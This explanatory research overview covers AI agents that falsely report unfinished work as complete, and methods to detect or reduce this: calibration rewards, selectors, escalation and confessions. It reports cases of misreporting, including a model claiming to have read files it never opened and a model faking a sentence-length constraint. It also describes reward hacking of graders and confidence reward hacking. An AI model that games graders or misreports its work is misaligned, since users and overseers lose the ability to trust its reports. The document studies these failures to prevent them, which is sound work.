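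Greenblatt mainly blames reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns high scores becomes more common. Scoring is straightforward when software can test the result, but a research summary is harder to score. If the grader judges it largely by how it looks, an agent can score better by hiding a gap than by admitting it.

Suppose an honest report on half-finished work scores 0.4, while a false claim of completion scores 0.9 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it. On average, the false claim scores higher unless the grader catches more than 56% of such claims. A grader who reads only the final report may catch far fewer.

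Some evidence supports this account. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, where finishing the work takes a lot of effort but claiming to have finished still takes little. But neither finding comes from an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect on work reports, and Smyth and colleagues didn't attempt one.

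A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, which might also explain why an agent stops early, but not why it fails to say so. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached its limit. Opus 4.6, whose limit was five times as high, usually got further before the problem appeared. But the files for OverclaimBench's security audit would fill only 3.5% of the smallest limit among the commercial models, and in one run Claude Fable 5 still left 59 of the 100 files unopened and claimed to have read the full source.

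The models may not detect the gaps in their work. The model that corrected a faulty proof while claiming to check it may be an example. However, when Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. The information was evidently available, though the model may not have used it when writing the report. Smyth and colleagues also found that more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead after an incomplete review, which is evidence against lack of ability as the main cause.

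Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility, in which no grader ever rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were short enough for the model to finish every time, "do the work and report it" and "report that the work is done" would have earned identical scores. The model could have learned the second habit, and the difference would show only on longer tasks that it didn't finish. Companies could check their training records for high-scoring false reports, which should be there if graders had rewarded them.

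Some of this behaviour might be deliberate. Greenblatt doubts that it usually is, and had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clearly intentional way. He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that worked in training. But a model deliberately trying to earn a high score might produce the same reports, so the reports alone can't rule out that the behaviour is deliberate.

### Asking the model directly

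If models usually admit gaps in their work when asked, one remedy is to ask. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not. The head of parks could likewise ask, "Which figures did you not compare with a source?"

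Building the question into the software worked less well. Greenblatt had the model follow a checklist and let it stop only after printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task. The model sometimes printed the statement when it was untrue. Perhaps a direct question works better because the answer doesn't determine whether the model can stop.

He also used a second AI as a reviewer, which helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced it too. He estimates that prompts and checks tailored to the particular problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another. These are one user's estimates from unusually hard tasks, and the extra checks also slowed the work.

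In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, disclosed 6% of the gaps in their work, while the three Claude models disclosed 27%. These results don't support what Greenblatt had heard from other users, that Codex oversold its work less than Claude did, though OverclaimBench used newer models and different tasks.

### Are newer models improving?

AI companies have begun to measure whether their own models claim to have finished work when they haven't. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour the company found in coding work.

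Greenblatt is sceptical of such measures because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect much better behaviour than he saw. He argues that these problems appear mostly on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. As models improve, a fixed set of test tasks becomes easier for them, so the scores can get better while users who give the models harder work see little change. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview described it as the company's best-aligned model by a significant margin. But on impossible tasks it cheated about 20% of the time when clearly told not to, a similar rate to earlier models.

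Tang and colleagues' analysis of real coding sessions, which Yang and colleagues cite, also suggests that the problem hasn't faded by itself. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems that developers had with agents, though that could partly be because other problems became rarer.

OverclaimBench doesn't cover more recent models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both estimates were for tasks as demanding for the new models as his had been for the old ones. He thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

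The software around an assistant could disclose simpler gaps itself, without waiting for more honest models. It already has the record that Smyth and colleagues used, so it could list the unopened files at the top of the report. On the parks memo, it could show that the assistant never opened the mowing contract or a fuel invoice. It couldn't show that the reason given for the overtime was a guess, because that gap doesn't involve an unopened file. The director would still depend on the model to disclose it.

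## Can a model learn when a draft label is warranted?

A list of files the assistant didn't open can support some draft labels but not others. "Unchecked" describes what the assistant did, so the record of its actions can show whether the label is accurate. "Probably wrong" is a prediction, so the assistant needs a well-calibrated probability of error. "Needs approval" depends on how serious a mistake would be and who has the authority to accept that risk, and the assistant may know neither. A model could learn to use one of these labels well and still use the others badly.

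### Comparing claims with the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which detects unfaithful claims, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a coding agent's complete work report and a record of what happened before the report was written, including the conversation, the commands the agent ran and their results. The record excludes anything that happened afterwards, so a user's later complaint can't reveal whether a claim was unfaithful.

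FaithDetector first picks out the statements in the report that the record could confirm or contradict. It then compares each one with the record, guided by the kinds of false claim that Yang and colleagues found in earlier cases. For a reported number or action, it looks for the entry that shows it. For a test result, it checks whether the test covered the same file and version. For a claim of success, it checks whether the agent did everything the claim covers, and for an explanation, whether anything in the record establishes the cause. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and reasons.

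Yang and colleagues compared this with simply asking GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same reports. Their main measure, macro-F1, reflects both missed claims and false alarms and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims.

| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 78.75% | 90.93% |
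| Unfaithful claims missed, out of about 480 (calculated) | about 195 | about 63 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of about 1,870 (calculated) | about 78 | about 42 |

In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this and the simple request didn't. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms come from being strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never looked for the file afterwards.

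The two methods differed in more than the list of known errors, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the list. The bigger limitation for draft labels is that FaithDetector checks only the claims a report contains, so it would not detect an agent's failure to mention files it skipped.

A labelling tool could instead start from each figure in the parks memo and search the record for its source. It would find the mowing price only in the notes. That is enough to justify the label "not compared with the contract", and the model doesn't have to estimate how likely the price is to be wrong.

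### Why honest confidence can earn the best score

To apply a "probably wrong" label, the model has to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, and ordinary training does little to reward honest estimates. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a confident guess carries no penalty.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty called the Brier score from the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. It still earns 1 for a right answer, but it loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong.

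Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The average penalty is then:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term, so the model does best by stating q = p, which makes the first term zero. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 if the model states 50% and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

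The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between the confidence and the outcome, the average penalty in this example would be 0.42 for reporting confidence honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the model would learn to overstate its confidence.

A model could also avoid a penalty for bad confidence by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Awarding a point for a right answer removes that incentive. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

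Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that training can again reward deliberately wrong answers if the squared penalty counts for more than the right answer. With double the penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. They call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on practical datasets. An assistant trained this way might give up on difficult sections of a memo and accurately label them as unreliable.

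### From a probability to a label

To turn a probability into a label, a developer has to decide how bad each kind of labelling mistake is. Let a be the cost of a needless label, b the cost of a missing one, and r the chance that a passage is wrong. Adding the label costs a(1 − r) on average, because it is needless whenever the passage is right. Leaving it off costs b × r. The label is therefore the cheaper choice when:

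r > a/(a + b)

If a missing label is nine times as bad as a needless one (a = 1, b = 9), the model should label anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The same formula gives the 5% threshold worked out earlier from the reader's side, where a needless label wasted 5 minutes on checking and a missing one lost the reader 95 minutes, after subtracting the checking time it saved.

This rule discourages a model from labelling everything to be safe, but only if the developer includes a, the penalty for an unneeded label. For passages with a 2% chance of error, the average penalty is 0.98 per passage if the model labels them all and 0.18 if it labels none. If training penalised only missing labels, a would be zero and the best policy would be to label every passage with any chance of error.

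Yang and colleagues see a similar problem in scoring work reports. A scorer that only checks for false claims favours agents that leave things out. They suggest testing a scorer on three reports about the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. All three should get the same task score but different reporting scores.

Good calibration doesn't prevent blanket labelling either. Suppose 20% of a model's statements are wrong and it gives every statement an 80% chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it labels every statement with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, it will label all of them. Useful labels also require the model to be less confident in its wrong statements than in its right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right statement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score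 of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question required facts from two paragraphs, which were mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model therefore had to notice when evidence was missing, much like an assistant filling in the mowing price without the contract.

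The table shows calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, among answers with similar confidence. The new tasks were six other question sets on subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia.

| Training | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right answers, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
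| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On familiar questions, the method nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. On new tasks, its calibration was still much better than that of ordinary training, which was worse than no training. But its error of 21 points on those tasks is very large compared with a labelling threshold of 10%. A passage with a 25% chance of being wrong could be given a 4% chance and get no label.

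In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to improve calibration on new tasks by asking the model how confident it was in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The model loses reward for any gap between the two confidences when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. They trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of questions. On those questions, the newer Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 17 points, compared with 22 under Damani's method and 48 under ordinary training. Its accuracy was about the same as under Damani's method.

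With the extra penalties, a model no longer scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right scores best by stating about 58%. This may be part of why the method helps, since models tend to be overconfident on new tasks and lowering their stated confidence corrects for that. On a task where the model was already well calibrated, the same adjustment could produce needless draft labels.

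Lee and Lee's results also show why calibration error can mislead. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method had a calibration error of only 16 points on new tasks, but its AUROC was 0.54. The model's confidence had moved closer to its overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so draft labels based on it would be nearly random. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was higher, at 0.69, but many labels would still be wrong. Both models are small, and a frontier model's confidence may be a better guide to its mistakes.

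### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

A system can use one part to write an answer and another to check whether it is reliable, or the same part for both. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two arrangements using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. The system could answer or say "I don't know". Abstaining is more drastic than adding a draft label, because the reader can still use a labelled answer, but both depend on spotting answers that are likely to be wrong.

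The scoring rule used a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scored 0.15, a wrong one scored -0.85 and abstaining scored 0, so answering had a positive expected score only if the answer had more than an 85% chance of being right.

In the simplest method, a confidence filter, the researchers asked the original model whether its own answer was true, then adjusted the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers. The alternative was a learned selector, an add-on to the same model that they trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. They tested both methods on the same answers to 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA set, and the results below are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

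| | Confidence filter | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Wrong answers among those given | 23.0% | 14.5% |

The selector released more answers than the filter and made fewer mistakes. The filter did especially badly at the 85% threshold, where it released two answers out of 2,000, which is equivalent to labelling almost all of them as doubtful.

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the answering model itself when to abstain. They ran four versions of the training three times each. Each change between versions helped in some runs and hurt in others. The best version scored 0.009 on average, compared with 0.042 for the selector. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't work here, because each run used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000.

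They point to a difficulty that would also apply to draft labels. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and encourages the better ones. If every response is an answer, raising the penalty for mistakes lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The higher penalty affects what the model learns only if the model sometimes abstains. Similarly, if an assistant never writes "not checked", training has no use of the label to reward, so a developer might first have to show it examples.

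The selector didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where 43% of the answers it released were graded wrong. Its average score was −0.012, so never answering would have scored better. Some of those answers were right, but the automatic grading rejected them because of unexpected wording. Even after a person reviewed a sample and corrected the grades, the selector showed no advantage over never answering. A company that trained a selector on budget memos would have to test it again before using it on contracts.

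### One confidence for ten pages

Most of these experiments ask the model for one answer to one question, but the parks memo has eighty figures. Suppose the mowing price has a 10% chance of being wrong, the fuel cost 5%, and each of the 78 audited figures 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one figure is wrong is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.999⁷⁸, or about 21%. A 10% threshold would put a draft label on the whole memo, although two figures account for most of the risk.

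Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to what the memo needs. The model attaches a confidence level to each sentence, and the reward depends on both that confidence and whether the sentence is judged factually correct. Training therefore requires judging every sentence, which is much more work than marking one answer.

Even if a model can estimate its confidence in each sentence, an error in one part of a long document can affect other parts. The whole overtime section relies on the guess about seasonal workers, and a recommendation to recruit earlier next year might be sensible if that guess is right. A model that judged each sentence separately could mark the guess as doubtful and leave the recommendation unmarked.

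### When should an assistant ask a person?

An assistant that knew the exact chance of a mistake would still need to decide whether the stakes justify involving someone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models make this decision in *Act or Escalate?*. Each model first predicted something from real records, such as whether a loan application had been approved or a hotel guest had cancelled. It then chose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a person. In most of the tests, the prompt included a simple rule for such cases and how often the rule was right.

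The models differed widely in how readily they passed on cases. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Based on the researchers' fitted line, Llama 3.3 70B would pass on more than half of its cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Model size and design didn't predict these differences. When the prompt didn't state an accuracy, the models overestimated their own in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

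DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking a person. By that measure, a model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. They also let the models reason for longer.

| Share of correct decisions to act or ask | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
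| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change had much effect on the Qwen model without the other. The model presumably needed the costs to identify the goal and the extra reasoning to work out the answer.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, did better still. The examples showed the model how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by how many times worse a mistake is than asking, and compare the result with 1. If a rule is right 80% of the time and a mistake is four times as bad as asking, then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the model should act. The fine-tuned Qwen model made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on film recommendations, which weren't in the training examples.

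But the model had learned the arithmetic, not how to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, the model used an invented figure, typically between 75% and 85%. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time, mainly because extreme cost ratios made the decision easy. With the ratio of four, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The parks memo is closer to this harder test, because nobody tells an assistant how likely the mowing price in a set of rough notes is to be right.

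These experiments also leave out who has the authority to approve the work. The town may require the finance director's signature on every budget memo, even when every figure is certain to be right. An assistant can't infer that requirement from its confidence or from how much harm a mistake would do. But the town can write the rule into its software, as GitHub does for draft pull requests, and then the model doesn't need to learn when to add the label.

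Where no rule exists, *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) may help. It bases the decision to ask for help on how likely the help is to improve the output, rather than on how unsure the agent is. An assistant might be very unsure about the overtime, but asking the director achieves nothing if the director doesn't know the reason for it either.

One approach puts the decision about when to seek help in a separate layer of software around the agent. The layer estimates how useful help would be and seeks it when the estimate is above a threshold, which it keeps adjusting. In tests on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, the layer sought help much less often than the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did on its own, and it missed useful help at a similar or lower rate.

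The layer also seeks help in a small random share of the cases below the threshold, because it can learn whether help was useful only by getting it. Draft labels have the same problem, since readers who check labelled passages will discover needless labels but may never discover missing ones. A company could address this by paying someone to check a small random sample of unlabelled passages.

### Confessing in a separate output

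All of these methods can fail if the grader favors confident answers. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that AI graders can be swayed by confident closing language. Suppose a grader adds a small bonus of 0.2 × q to the reward with the Brier penalty, where q is the model's stated confidence. If p is its actual chance of being right, the reward is then highest when it states p + 0.1, so a model with an 85% chance of being right would state 95%. Its apparent chance of error would fall from 15% to 5%, and a rule that applies the draft label above 10% would no longer apply it.

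OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it achieved each item, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. If the model cheated and the grader missed it, the model can keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

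In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't manage this, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had. It wrote in its confession that the letter did not comply.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If that figure is a share of all answers, the model would have failed to confess a larger share of its misbehaviour. For example, if it misbehaved in 20% of its answers, it would have concealed or overlooked about a fifth of those cases.

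In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model's answers increasingly fooled the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because the truth is usually the easiest thing to get past a grader. It is hard to write a letter in which every sentence has exactly the right length, and hard to check one, but a model can easily point to a sentence with the wrong number of words, and a grader can quickly confirm it. Even if a lie would fool the grader half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more often than that.

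This argument is strongest for shortcuts the model knows it took. Many draft labels concern things it overlooked, such as the line about playground repairs. OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an unnoticed mistake. But a confession has to list everything the answer should have contained, so writing one might lead the model to reread the notes and find the line.

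Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When the model had misbehaved, training mostly replaced expressions of uncertainty with clear admissions. Results seemed to get worse on one test of whether models deliberately underperform, but in most of those cases the model had admitted giving wrong answers without stating its motive. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems nobody thought to include.

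A company could turn confessions into draft labels by printing each admitted failure next to the passage it concerns. It would need to shorten the list first, because the model is rewarded for covering all the uncertainties and the reward doesn't account for the reader's time (a in the threshold formula). The two rewards could also stop being separate once users see the confessions. If users rated answers with admissions lower, and the company trained the main model on those ratings, admitting a fault would again reduce the model's reward.

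*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates answering from honest reporting further. It puts the reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training the add-on can't change how the main model works.

### Would the habit survive retraining?

Companies often retrain their models, and a model that reports its failures well may stop doing so after retraining. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model already tended to admit when it had failed to solve one. The training rewarded only correct solutions, so admitting a failure earned nothing.

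The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of them, but one reported only 26% of its failures and another reported 90%. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, was enough to make the share of reported failures range from 19% to 85%. This share also varied a lot among larger models, although their success at the task varied more than the smaller models' did.

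The same problem occurred with a phrase unrelated to admitting failure. Feng and colleagues taught the model to write "Thanks for the question." in some of its responses, with no rule about when. After further training, the share of responses containing the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. They then taught the model to write the phrase after marker A in the prompt and leave it out after marker B. At the end of training, 19 of the 20 models still followed this rule perfectly.

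This suggests giving draft labels an equally explicit rule. "Write 'not checked' beside any figure whose source you did not open" is much closer to the marker than "mention important limitations" is. The comparison is inexact because the marker was visible in the prompt, while an assistant would have to check its own record.

Feng and colleagues also made the admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, but this reduced the smallest models' success on the puzzles. Rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI does, might also stabilise them, but these experiments didn't test that. A developer would therefore need to measure a model's labelling again after each round of training, even if its other scores hadn't changed.

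### Has anyone trained a draft label as such?

None of these experiments trained an assistant to put draft labels on its own documents and scored it on whether each label was warranted. The calibration methods train a model to produce a confidence score, the selector determines whether to show an answer, and confessions go into a separate output that users may never see.

The closest example is a much simpler system than an AI assistant. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small classifier to read a short text and answer "yes", "no" or "TBD". "TBD" means that there isn't enough evidence to act or refuse, and that a person or another process should look at the case. Most such systems add this option afterwards, by rejecting answers with low confidence. Chandrasekaran instead included cases marked "TBD" in the training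 examples, so the classifier could learn to recognize them.

On 44,597 test cases, the classifier scored 0.80 for "TBD" on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below its 0.83 for "yes" and 0.85 for "no". So a model can learn deferral as a separate category. But this classifier reads at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and judges text it is given, so it doesn't have to keep track of what it did while writing ten pages. Chandrasekaran also states that each new use would need its own calibration and testing.

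A developer could use existing methods to train an assistant to use the "unchecked" label. The developer could give the assistant thousands of tasks like the parks memo and hide the contract in half of them, much as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs. Software would use the record of each task to identify which figures the assistant had compared with a source. The assistant would lose 1 point for each needless label and 9 for each missing one, in a reward separate from the memo's score. The developer would then test the assistant on other kinds of documents and repeat the training several times to see whether it still placed the labels correctly.

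The "probably wrong" label would be harder to train, because someone would have to know the real reason for the overtime in every example.
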